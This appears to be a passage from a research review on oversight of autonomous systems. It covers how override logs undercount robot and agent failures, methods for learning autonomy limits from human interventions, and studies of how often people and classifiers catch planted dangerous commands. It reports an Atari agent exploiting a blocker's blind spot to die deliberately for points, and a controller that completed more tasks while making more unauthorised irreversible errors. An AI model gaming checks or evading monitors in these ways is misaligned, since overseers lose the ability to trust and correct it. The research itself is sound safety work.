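Suppose an operator does check every run. In 1,000 visits to a crossing, supervisors took over 50 times, and the robot failed on 10 of the 950 visits it completed alone. If it would have handled all 50 overridden visits correctly, its failure rate over the 1,000 visits is 1 percent. If it would have failed on all 50, the rate is 6 percent. The operator can't narrow this range from the records without further assumptions. If the robot must be right more than 95 percent of the time before it may act alone, the operator can't tell whether it meets that standard.

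The range is as wide as the share of visits on which a person stepped in. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the corresponding result for lending, where the uncertain cases are loans that an officer refused and the model would have approved. The paper comments on a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a randomised trial gives firmer answers about people than about the machine. If an operator randomly assigns trips to a cautious or a relaxed set of takeover rules and records the outcomes, it can measure the difference in how well the two sets sort safe trips from unsafe ones without guessing any missing outcomes. The operator can still only put bounds on how the robot would perform alone, although pooling both groups makes those bounds tighter.

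Differences between supervisors can also supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which starts with the cases that the most lenient judge released, all of which have known outcomes. The analyst removes the cases that the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares the two failure rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses a related idea. If cases are assigned to decision-makers roughly at random, outcomes observed under one person can stand in for those that another person's decisions left unobserved.

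For a robot, relaxed supervisors, like the "hands-off" participants in Guo and colleagues' study, are the useful ones because they let runs continue to an outcome. The method fails where all supervisors behave alike. If every supervisor takes over at a certain crossing, the records cannot be used to tell how the robot would have done there.

### Learning from marked failures and unmarked runs

An analyst can also treat the log as a partial list of failures, since some of the runs it leaves unmarked are failures too. Machine-learning researchers call this *learning from positive and unlabelled data*. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) addresses the problem for a database of over 4,000 proteins with a particular function. Biologists had identified these proteins, but no one keeps a list of proteins that don't belong in the database.

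They assumed that the marked cases are a completely random selection of the positive ones, so every positive case has the same chance *c* of being marked. The probability of a mark in a given situation is then the probability of a positive case multiplied by *c*. An analyst can train an ordinary model to predict marks and divide its output by *c* to estimate the probability of a positive case. If only the ranking matters, the analyst can skip the division, because dividing every output by the same number doesn't change the order.

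This assumption is badly wrong in the two-crossing example, where a failure has an 81 percent chance of reaching the log at A and a 15 percent chance at B. If the analyst knew that 34 percent of all failures reach the log and used that figure for both crossings, the corrected estimates would be about 48 failures at A and 22 at B, almost the reverse of the true numbers.

Estimating *c* from the data may be even harder. Elkan and Noto average the model's predictions over the marked cases. In a synthetic test where 20 percent of the positive cases were marked, this gave an estimate of 19.3 percent. But their proof requires that the recorded features of a marked case leave no doubt that it is positive. A protein's description might come close to meeting this requirement, but a crossing's location doesn't, since the robot succeeds at both crossings most of the time. With location as the only feature,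 their estimator gives a *c* of about 1.3 percent, which implies about 1,760 failures in 2,000 visits when there were 70.

Later work allows the chance of a mark to vary. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) lets it depend on any recorded feature. In its medical example, the chance is the probability that a doctor tests a patient multiplied by the probability that the doctor stores the result, much like detection rate times logging rate. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note that marked cases are often the more obvious ones. Allowing for such a bias improved their classifiers even when they didn't know how the marks had come about.

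These positive-unlabeled learning methods all assume that every marked case is truly positive, but a supervisor may override an action as a precaution when nothing was wrong with it. The chance that an override is logged may also depend on an unrecorded factor, such as whether the supervisor was watching another robot. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that modelling is impossible in that case unless the missing variables become available.

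### When weighting works and when only bounds are possible

If the operator knows how likely a failure is to reach the log in each situation, they can easily correct the totals by counting each entry as one divided by that probability. An entry from crossing A counts as 1.23 failures and one from B as 6.67, which gives the correct totals of 20 and 50. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*.

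*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which outcomes are missing for some people whom an algorithm assessed. Weighting gives a single answer if, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is known is unrelated to what it is, and if every kind of case has a reasonable chance of having its outcome recorded. Without any assumption about which outcomes are missing, the data give only a range of answers.

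Both conditions can fail in an override log. If supervisors react to a siren that the software doesn't record, visits with the same recorded features differ in risk, and the weights are wrong. If nobody ever detects failures at a crossing, there are no entries to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a similar problem with cases that experts always exclude. A model's predictions for those cases are extrapolations, and standard corrections often fail even if the records contain everything the experts knew.

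Weighting is also fragile when a failure has only a small probability of reaching the log. If the true figure at B is 15 percent but the operator believes it is 25 percent, the estimate is 30 failures instead of 50. Even with the correct percentage, one chance entry more or less changes the estimate by almost seven failures.

A rough range is sometimes enough to compare A and B. Suppose the operator knows only that between 70 and 90 percent of failures at A reach the log, and between 10 and 30 percent at B. The expected entries then imply 18 to 23 failures at A and 25 to 75 at B. If we assume again that nobody made precautionary overrides, the operator can tell that B is worse, but still has no precise rate for B.

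In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2023) apply this kind of reasoning to handing over decisions when people had information that the records lack. *Confounding* means that this hidden information influenced both the person's choice and the outcome. For example, a doctor may notice something about a patient and choose the treatment accordingly without writing it down.

In their toy example, a hidden fact is true in half of all cases. Action 1 earns 2 points if the fact is true, action 2 earns 1 point if it is false, and either action earns nothing otherwise. People who can partly see the fact choose the better action 80 percent of the time and average 1.2 points. A machine that always took action 1 would average 1.0. But because people mostly took action 1 when it suited the case, action 1 averages 1.6 in the records. An analyst who relied on that figure would replace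 the people with a machine that scores lower than they do.

Records of a robot acting alone can mislead in the same way. Supervisors leave the robot alone when a crossing looks easy, so its success rate on those visits exaggerates how well it would do across all visits.

Gao and Yin address this with a number called Γ (gamma), which limits how much the hidden information could matter. The odds that a person chooses an action, as estimated from the records, may differ from the true odds in a particular case by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden information. If Γ is 4 and the records suggest a probability of 50 percent, the true one lies between 20 and 80 percent. The method weights the records as unfavourably to the machine as these limits allow. In the toy example, the machine's score falls to 1.0, so the cases stay with the people.

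In tests on simulated decisions based on loan applications and a stroke trial, the method did best when Γ matched the amount of confounding built into the simulation. Setting Γ too high made the results worse, although they were still better than the baseline. For a robot, Γ might be close to 1 if supervisors see only the video that the robot also uses, and larger if they can also hear the street or know what usually happens there. The method also needs an outcome for every recorded decision, so it can't make up for runs that nobody checked.

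### A closed crossing stays closed

When an operator closes a crossing to autonomous driving, the robot no longer crosses there autonomously, so the log will record no autonomous failures there, whatever the robot's real failure rate. If the closure was a mistake, later entries won't provide the evidence to correct it. The robot will keep stopping there even if the original cause was glare from a shop window that has since gone, or a fault that the next software update fixed.

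If an operator wrongly leaves a crossing open, by contrast, the failures continue, so a complaint or an accident may eventually reveal the problem even if supervisors miss it. But the override log may be as empty as it is for a closed crossing, especially if nobody watches the robot cross. An operator who reads only the log can't distinguish a closed crossing from one that nobody watches or one that the robot handles perfectly.

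Moving the boundary can also change how well the humans perform. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify galaxy images of the kind that a deferral system had passed on. After training on unbalanced data, the system had passed on a very one-sided mixture of galaxy types. People who received this sort of mixture were less accurate on the more common type than people who received a balanced one. If an operator closes a crossing because supervisors handle it well, the supervisors' accuracy may change once they receive only hard crossings.

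To escape the loop, an operator has to accept some risk or loss to learn. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) works out how best to make this trade-off when outcomes appear only after acceptance, as with loans. In its simplest case, the best policy uses an acceptance threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early on, a lender should accept some applicants who look slightly unprofitable, because seeing whether they repay helps it judge later applicants. A robot operator could similarly allow more trial runs at first than the immediate benefit would justify, provided someone can stop the robot before it hurts anybody.

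### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to audit a random sample of runs without an override. Among the visits without an override, about 4 of 984 at crossing A and 42 of 992 at crossing B hide a failure. If reviewers check 200 of these visits at each crossing, they should find about 1 failure at A and 9 at B, which is enough to reveal the mistake in the ranking. At three minutes a visit, this takes 20 hours. Rare failures take far more audits to find. To show that fewer than 1 visit in 10,000 ends in a hidden failure, reviewers would need to audit about 30,000 visits and find no failures. They would still miss anything outside the camera's view.

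The sample has to be random. Anthropic re-graded Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The results can show how often flagged sessions were harmful, but not how often sessions in general were harmful.

An operator can measure the detection rate directly by planting test failures. For its experiment on dangerous commands, Anthropic changed only the text of a permission prompt, so nothing harmful could run if the person approved it. The operator can also measure the logging rate by checking whether each caught test was logged properly. However, estimating a detection rate of 30 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 tests, and the operator may need that many for every type of failure. Planting a failure on a moving robot is also much harder than editing a prompt. Supervisors who expect tests may become more alert than usual, which is welcome but makes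 the measured rate too high.

In *shadow running*, the system proposes an action in every case while a human does the work. This provides information about closed crossings without letting the robot drive there. D'Amour points out that developers can run an AI system on past cases in this way, but once a loan officer has seen the AI's advice, nobody can find out what the officer would have decided without it. Shadow running requires full human labour, so the operator gives up the savings from autonomy while it lasts. Also, if the robot would have gone but the human waited, nobody learns whether going was safe. Once the robot's choice differs from the human's, its later proposals concern situations that it might never have reached by itself.

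Supervised re-trials produce the missing outcomes. The operator lets the robot attempt a random share of visits to a closed crossing while someone watches only that crossing. Weighting is possible again because the selection is random and the operator knows the share. By the rule of three, 300 re-trials without a failure or a takeover would put the failure rate below about 1 percent, if the supervisor misses nothing. At 20 visits a day, re-trying one in 20 would take 300 days. Re-trying every visit would take 15 days but would concentrate the risk and need a dedicated supervisor throughout. Where a single failure could kill someone, simulation or a closed track may be the only acceptable place to start.

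Expiry dates take almost no effort to set, and they prevent a restriction from lasting merely because nobody revisits it. The operator could have each closure expire after six months, or at the next major software update, and then return the crossing to supervised re-trials. Reopening the crossing automatically would be reckless, since time passing is no evidence that the robot has improved. Most re-trials will be wasted if most closures were justified, so busy crossings should probably come first. Permissions should expire too, because a thousand good visits with last year's software are weak evidence of how the robot will perform after three updates.

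## Experiments in which machines learn limits from human interventions

Since 2017, several research teams have trained machines on human interventions and measured how well the resulting limits worked. Most of these researchers knew how often the system had acted in each kind of situation and whether anyone was watching when it did. An operator with an ordinary override log has to guess both, so these results are closer to a best case than to a forecast of what the operator would get.

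### A blocker that imitates its overseer

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn by trial and error without ever making certain mistakes. They defined one outcome as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

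A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program proposed a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. The software stored every proposal, blocked or not. The team then trained an image classifier, the "blocker", to imitate the human's decisions. They chose a threshold meant to block every catastrophic action, even if it also blocked some harmless ones. The blocker then took over from the human and supervised the program for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

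Without oversight, the program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong blocker also worked on programs not used in its training, including one that the team had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Another version of the program was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. It kept causing them at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, once the program had stopped entering the zone, further training gradually made it forget what it had learned about the zone, so it went back in. A limit may therefore have to stay in place even after the system seems to have learned to respect it.

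In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level and score more than on the second. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The blocker presumably failed because the position looked unlike the rest of the game.

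The team then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. A few wrong labels had apparently caused most of the remaining deaths, even though the overseers had worked at reduced speed and knew exactly what to look for. An operator who trains a model on an override log should probably spend an afternoon checking the labels first.

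### Blind spots and noisy feedback

A blocker can only learn a limit that depends on something it can detect. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that lack the relevant information. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real street, the car can't distinguish a situation with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on in both.

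They call a situation, as the agent represents it, a *blind spot* if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. A single "unacceptable" label from the overseer therefore proves that a situation is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out, because the next real situation that looks the same might contain the ambulance. Applied literally in a city, this definition would probably make nearly every crossing a blind spot, so an operator would have to decide how rare a problem must be to be ignored.

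The method first estimates how noisy the labels are and combines the labels for each situation. It then trains a classifier to find blind spots among situations the agent hasn't visited. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, as ambulances do with vehicle size and colour.

The team tested the method on two simple games, a fruit-catching game and a version of Flappy Bird. Some of the fruits or pipes were dangerous in a way the agent couldn't detect. A program with full information acted as the overseer. The table gives results for unvisited situations in the fruit game. The F1 score is 1 when the classifier finds every blind spot without a false alarm, and it falls towards 0 as misses and false alarms increase.

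| Type of feedback | F1, strict overseer | F1, lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the agent's action in randomly chosen situations | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, followed by a review of the agent's differing choices | 0.453 | 0.152 |

Random judgements did far better than corrections because they covered all the situations evenly. An override log consists of corrections, so this is some of the best evidence for auditing runs at random. Corrections were the only type of feedback that scored higher with the lenient overseer, who tolerated everything except seriously bad actions. The strict overseer redirected the agent so early that it never came near the danger, so the log contained little information about where the danger began. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, however, because the lenient overseer defined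 fewer situations as blind spots.

In Flappy Bird, the team let the agent ask for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. With the lenient overseer, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. An agent trained on corrections scored −125 while asking on only 14 percent of steps. This closed more than half of the gap between the other two agents, but the agent would still be unsuitable where a crash matters.

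### Choosing among four levels of autonomy

The blocker and the blind-spot classifier both output yes or no, but the competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues has the four levels of autonomy described earlier, from a person doing the job to the robot acting alone. For every situation, the robot chooses an action and a level together by finding the plan that reaches its goal with the fewest resources, counting human effort as one of them.

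To make such a plan, the robot estimates how likely a person is to approve, disapprove or override each action in each situation, and updates the estimate after every response. If the person disapproves, the robot stays where it is and the request was wasted. If the person overrides the action, the robot ends up wherever the person takes it.

For example, suppose that doing the job by hand takes a person 5 units of effort, answering a request takes 3, watching takes 2, and an override takes another 15. At one door, people approve 90 percent of requests and override 5 percent of attempts. Asking then takes 3.3 units on average, because the robot sometimes has to ask again, and acting under supervision takes 2.75, so the robot should go ahead while someone watches. At a busy crosswalk, people approve half of the requests and override 30 percent of attempts. Asking takes 6 units and supervision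 takes 6.5, so having a person take the robot across requires the least effort.

Acting alone needs no human effort, so a robot that only minimized that effort would usually choose it. To prevent this, a list limits which levels the robot may use in each situation. But a robot that never tries a new level can't learn how people would respond to it, so Basich and colleagues use *gated exploration*. The robot occasionally considers a level next to its current one, preferring levels that it expects to need little human effort. If that level isn't on the list yet, the robot must get a person's permission before trying it.

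They proved that the robot eventually settles on the best level in every situation, whatever its initial predictions about people. The proof's main conditions are that the person's responses follow fixed probabilities, the robot keeps encountering every situation, and people are willing to permit each level on the way from the starting level to the best one.

The "best" level of autonomy here is the system's competence, defined as the level with the lowest penalty for someone who knew exactly how the human would respond. Basich and colleagues stress that competence describes the human and the robot together, not the robot's underlying ability, and that a supervisor who misunderstands the robot can lower it. By the same logic, a supervisor who trusts the robot too much can raise it. A robot could therefore converge perfectly to this level and still cross alone at a place where it often fails.

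The first simulation was of a campus delivery robot that had to pass crosswalks and doors. Some crosswalks had poor visibility, which the robot couldn't represent, and door colours meant different things in different buildings. In the first episode, the robot asked for approval for 45.8 percent of its actions. After 150 episodes on a single route, it left 12.5 percent of its actions to a person and did the rest alone. By then, after about 275 human responses, it had chosen the best level of autonomy in almost all the situations it could still reach. Across all situations, the figure was only about 90 percent, because the robot had stopped visiting the others.

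With random routes, the robot got about 95 percent of all situations right after the same number of episodes, and close to 100 percent after 450 episodes and about 375 responses. Variety in the robot's work helps it learn limits that hold elsewhere. In a second simulation, a car learned to drive into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and reached almost 90 percent accuracy with fewer than 60 responses.

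These numbers are small enough that an operator could collect them in weeks. However, the researchers scored the robot against the level that best fitted a simulated human's responses, not against accidents, and they left experiments with people to future work. The results therefore show that the system quickly learns a consistent supervisor's preferences, but not whether those preferences are right.

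### Treating silence as approval

Many methods that learn from interventions copy what the person did after taking over and discard the rest of the recording. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also uses the rest. It assumes that the supervisor considers some range of behaviour good enough. The supervisor does nothing while the robot stays within that range, even if they would have driven differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

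The method turns this assumption into constraints on a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), which measures how bad action *a* is in situation *s*. The threshold *B* separates actions that are good enough from bad ones.

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* for every action that the supervisor let pass
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* for the robot's last actions before a takeover
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) during a takeover, where *a* is the supervisor's action and *a*′ is any alternative

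The robot always picks the action with the lowest score. Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. With *B* set to 0, a score of 0.4 for an action that the supervisor allowed adds 0.4 to the loss, and a score of −0.3 for an action just before a takeover adds 0.3.

Someone also has to decide how many of the actions before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps, about three metres of driving, because their car planned that far ahead.

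Copying only the corrections can fail badly. Spencer and colleagues constructed a small example in which a robot can turn left or right, and turning left always leads to a place where the supervisor takes over. A robot that learns to copy the supervisor's response there makes no copying errors, so it may keep turning left forever. Under the constraints on *Q*, the left turn itself counts as bad. The theory also covers logs that contain only emergency stops, with no demonstration of what to do instead. If the supervisor follows the assumed rule, such a log is enough to learn a policy close to the best available.

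Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a right turn. They told the human supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible. The car learned to avoid collisions reliably after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. A method that learned from the corrections alone needed only 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, but its final steering was about 60 percent jerkier and the car weaved. Imitation of complete human demonstrations hadn't produced a collision-free turn after 1,680 steps. In this test, also learning from the times when the supervisor didn't intervene made the driving smoother but didn't make the car safe any sooner.

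The method assumes that the supervisor applies the same standard everywhere and never misses a departure from it. Spencer and colleagues tested the first assumption in a racing game, with a neural network as the supervisor. The network often gave very different scores to similar situations, so it labelled some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad. The car learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, both with this method and with the one that used corrections alone. More data couldn't improve performance further because the labels contradicted one another.

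The experiments also varied how readily a simulated supervisor stepped in. A very eager supervisor spent a lot of effort and prevented mistakes the car could have learned from. A very passive one hardly ever intervened, and the car failed to learn. An intermediate level of tolerance gave the best driving for the least effort.

A passive supervisor holds back because of a high standard for stepping in, but supervisors also fail to step in when they don't notice a problem. At the earlier crossing behind parked vans, supervisors caught only 15 of the grocery robot's 50 failures. Expert Intervention Learning would label the robot's actions in the other 35 as good enough. If the robot can't tell the failures apart, 70 percent of the evidence about them is wrong, and collecting data from more visits wouldn't change that share. The method would need an estimate of the detection rate so that it could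 give less weight to the absence of an override where supervisors miss many failures.

### Spreading one intervention over the next second

Expert Intervention Learning performed poorly in a later comparison. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had a human train several methods in a driving simulator for 10,000 steps each, then tested the cars on new roads without help. Cars trained with Expert Intervention Learning reached their destination 1 percent of the time, although the human had been in control for 69 percent of the training. The harder task may explain this result, rather than the assumption about silence. The toy car weighed a few hand-picked features and chose among 64 prepared manoeuvres, whereas the simulated car received 259 numbers describing its surroundings and had to set its own steering and acceleration.

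An agent trained with the method Cai and colleagues proposed reached the destination 76 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the best older method and 95 percent for the human driver. Training took 12 minutes, with the human in control for 29 percent of it.

The method predicts the car's path over the next ten steps (one second) and draws it on the supervisor's screen. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes over. The method then assumes that the supervisor would prefer the same correction to the car's own action at each of the next *L* predicted positions, and trains on all of these preferences. One intervention therefore provides several training examples, including some for positions that the car never reached because the supervisor stepped in.

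The choice of *L* involves a trade-off. Steering left is the right way around a parked van now and for a few tenths of a second, but after a full second it may take the car into oncoming traffic. Cai and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, the car's shortfall against the human grows no faster than

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the error left over from training, δ_pref measures how badly the copied corrections fit the predicted positions, and δ_dist measures how far the training situations differ from those the car would meet by itself. A larger *L* reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref. In the driving tests, four steps worked best.

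Most of the benefit came from spreading the corrections beyond the moments of takeover. When a program replaced the human in the experiment, the full method succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a version that learned only from the supervisor's actions at takeover.

An override marks a stretch of road rather than a point, so an analyst who files each takeover under the exact position where it happened will draw limits that are too narrow. The forecasts, however, assume that the car will repeat its current action for the whole second, when it might have steered away by itself. Some of the takeovers they prompt will therefore be precautionary, and a log kept with this display would probably overstate how often the car was about to crash.

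### Handing the timing to a learned agent

In all these methods, a person chooses when to intervene. Xue, An and Yan argue in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that machines shouldn't imitate that choice. Supervisors get tired, react late over a slow connection, and tend to be too cautious near anything dangerous. In a simulated drive, a model trained to imitate people's interventions triggered a request for help when the car was safe, probably because the people it imitated had been nervous near hazards.

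Their alternative is to train a separate *gating agent* that decides when to call a person. Afterwards, the person says whether the call was justified and whether their latest period of control went better than the previous one. Judging a call afterwards is easier than spotting danger in real time. But people review only the calls the gating agent makes, so they never directly assess the moments when it should have called and didn't.

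Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automated most of the human's work. Their robot arm learns a task by trial and error while a second learning program, the scheduler, chooses how the arm is controlled. The scheduler can leave the robot's own policy in control, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a scripted sequence such as opening the gripper and trying the grasp again. It learns the value of each option from whether the task succeeds, with a penalty for using help. A human can still take over if something looks unsafe.

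They tried this on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, with 60 test episodes per task. The average success rate was 89.67 percent, against 83.67 percent for the two best alternatives, a difference of 18 successes in 300 episodes. The difference in human effort was far larger. People controlled 0.77 percent of the training steps, compared with 54.03 percent under a method where an operator made the corrections and 14.29 percent under the least demanding alternative.

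Humans or automated help, rather than the robot's own policy, controlled the robot for 56.04 percent of the training steps, although the share under human control was low. A log of only the human overrides would make a heavily assisted robot look almost independent, so the log should include automated takeovers too. The help was also specific to each task. In tests on two of the tasks, removing the scripted sequences cut the success rate to zero.

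UniIntervene++ directly addresses the feedback loop in which a closed situation produces no new evidence. From time to time, it makes the robot's own policy act without help for a short period. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, or if it finishes the task. These periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot strays or triggers a safety stop. On a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from 0 to 88.33 percent during training, and its share of control rose from 35.78 to 90.51 percent.

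This resembles the supervised re-trials an operator could run at a closed crossing. But Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without these trials, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from them. Experimenting is also much easier with a robot arm than on a street, because a failed grasp wastes only a few seconds.

### Replaying the choices that nobody made

With a software agent, unlike a robot, an operator can copy the whole environment, try a different action in each copy, and compare what happens. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to obtain the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take, which ordinary logs lack.

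The experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which language-model agents use tools to carry out users' requests. At each decision point, an agent may be able to ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. For each available action, the researchers copied the environment, forced the agent to take that action for a single turn and then let it finish by itself. This gave 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. The researchers scored each outcome for success and subtracted penalties for interaction and for critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation.

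From these outcomes, they trained a controller to rank the available actions at each point. When the controller ran throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 92.7 percent of decision points, and the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.071. The team then added a rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller has made the same choice three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at 22.6 percent of decision points and the score rose by 0.034.

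Part of the difference comes from the training data. Each label shows what happens after one intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the labels become inaccurate when the controller intervenes repeatedly. An operator who used an override log to restrict many situations at once would face a similar problem, because each override happened while the robot was otherwise free to act.

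On task types not used in development, average gains for three model sizes ranged from 0.022 to 0.058. For two of the three, the uncertainty across task types was large enough to include no gain. The experiments also didn't establish that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

Two further findings matter more for setting limits on autonomy. Critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation of the final system for which Liu and colleagues reported them, so a controller can complete more tasks while causing more of the harm that limits are meant to prevent. The labels were also unstable. When the team repeated the replays three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points shared by the runs. Even with a perfect copy of the situation, an operator would need to replay each action many times and penalize irreversible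 errors much more heavily.

### Real supervisors and rare harms

With a consistent overseer and well-controlled exposure, a few hundred human responses or a few hours of watching were enough to learn useful limits. The overseers were unusual, however. Two of the researchers watched the Atari games themselves, programs supervised the blind-spot agents, and the competence-aware systems learned from simulated feedback. The person who supervised the toy car had practised stepping in at the same degree of danger every time, whereas ordinary users in the *Q-OIL* study tended to step in when progress stalled.

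The catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues chose were also unusual, because a last-moment action could avert all of them. In Pong, the overseer had to move the paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone. Many real failures begin much earlier. If a grocery robot takes a wrong turn onto a road without a pavement, its last action before a collision may be no worse than the ten before it, and a limit learned from the moment of the override will be in the wrong place.

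Rare harms also take an enormous amount of watching. Saunders and colleagues express the human time required, *C*, as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

where *t* is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. But the fresh program tried to enter the forbidden zone all the time. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples from such a program would have taken 110 days. The better a system already is, the longer people have to watch it to learn where it still needs them.

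For a grocery robot that comes close to injuring someone on one visit in 10,000, collecting 120 examples would take 1.2 million visits. At 30 seconds a visit, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and the supervisor would have to catch every case. Dangerous situations on a street also vary more than those in which a paddle is at the bottom of a screen, so 120 examples would hardly be enough.

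Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes, for instance with an agent trained in simulation to cause them. This would greatly reduce the time a human has to spend watching. But the resulting limits would cover only the dangers in the simulator. If it had no ambulances, the car would again keep driving when it met one.

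## Experiments and audits on how well people intervene

A supervisor can err by letting a failure pass (a *missed override*) or by stepping in when the system would have done fine. Researchers can't tell from an ordinary override log how often either happens, but they can find out by planting errors or by asking experts to review past decisions.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment of this kind is Anthropic's, published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and had them work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic describes them as developers, so most should have been able to recognise the danger.

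Only 143 testers (13.6 percent, plus or minus about two percentage points) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which blocks or allows actions without asking the user. It blocked 937 of them (89 percent), and this rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused.

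These figures imply that 110 commands got past both the classifier and the testers. Testers caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, so a human check behind the classifier would add even less than one would expect from the 13.6 percent.

The comparison doesn't count refusals of harmless commands, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that on real traffic the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

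The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, which probably made them more careless than a developer working on a real project. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch a smaller share of subtler ones.

Each tester saw only one planted danger, so the 14 percent refusal rate is a group average. It could mean that 14 percent of testers would refuse every dangerous command, or that every tester would refuse about one in seven. In the first case, an operator could solve much of the problem by choosing better supervisors. In the second, they would have to change the prompts or the workload. The decline over a session also comes from comparing different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts before the planted one may have been the fastest clickers.

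### Needless refusals

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how often people approve actions that go beyond a task and how often they refuse actions the task requires. In one part of the study, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant over a scripted day of e-mail and travel. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants refused 59.6 percent of the excess actions and about 6 percent of the required ones.

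Participants in Yan's study had nothing at stake either, so low stakes can't be the only reason Anthropic's testers caught so little. But excess actions were common in Yan's study, the session took about 11 minutes, and participants had no programming to do at the same time.

Refusal rates varied widely between actions. Of the 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, while only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. A log of these refusals would make public posts look almost seven times as much of a problem as phone calls, although the assistant overstepped its task equally often with both. Many participants may have welcomed the phone call. Refusals therefore partly measure what people mind, which an operator may also want to know but which differs from how often the agent exceeds its instructions.

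About 87 percent of this group's refusals were of excess actions. This share depends heavily on how common such actions are. If only one action in 1,000 were excessive and both refusal rates stayed the same, 10,000 actions would produce about six correct refusals and 590 needless ones. People would probably refuse less often if nearly every prompt were harmless, but they would probably also catch fewer of the excess actions.

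The surrounding software also affected how often people approved excess actions. Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four categories of action, and mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant asked them about an excess action, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent among people who had set no rules. The comparison is imperfect because those who wrote rules saw only the prompts their own rules triggered. In a third group, a model filtered out most of the harmless actions, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were for excess actions. Those participants blocked 53.9 percent of the excess actions, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

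### Convincing mistakes and automation complacency

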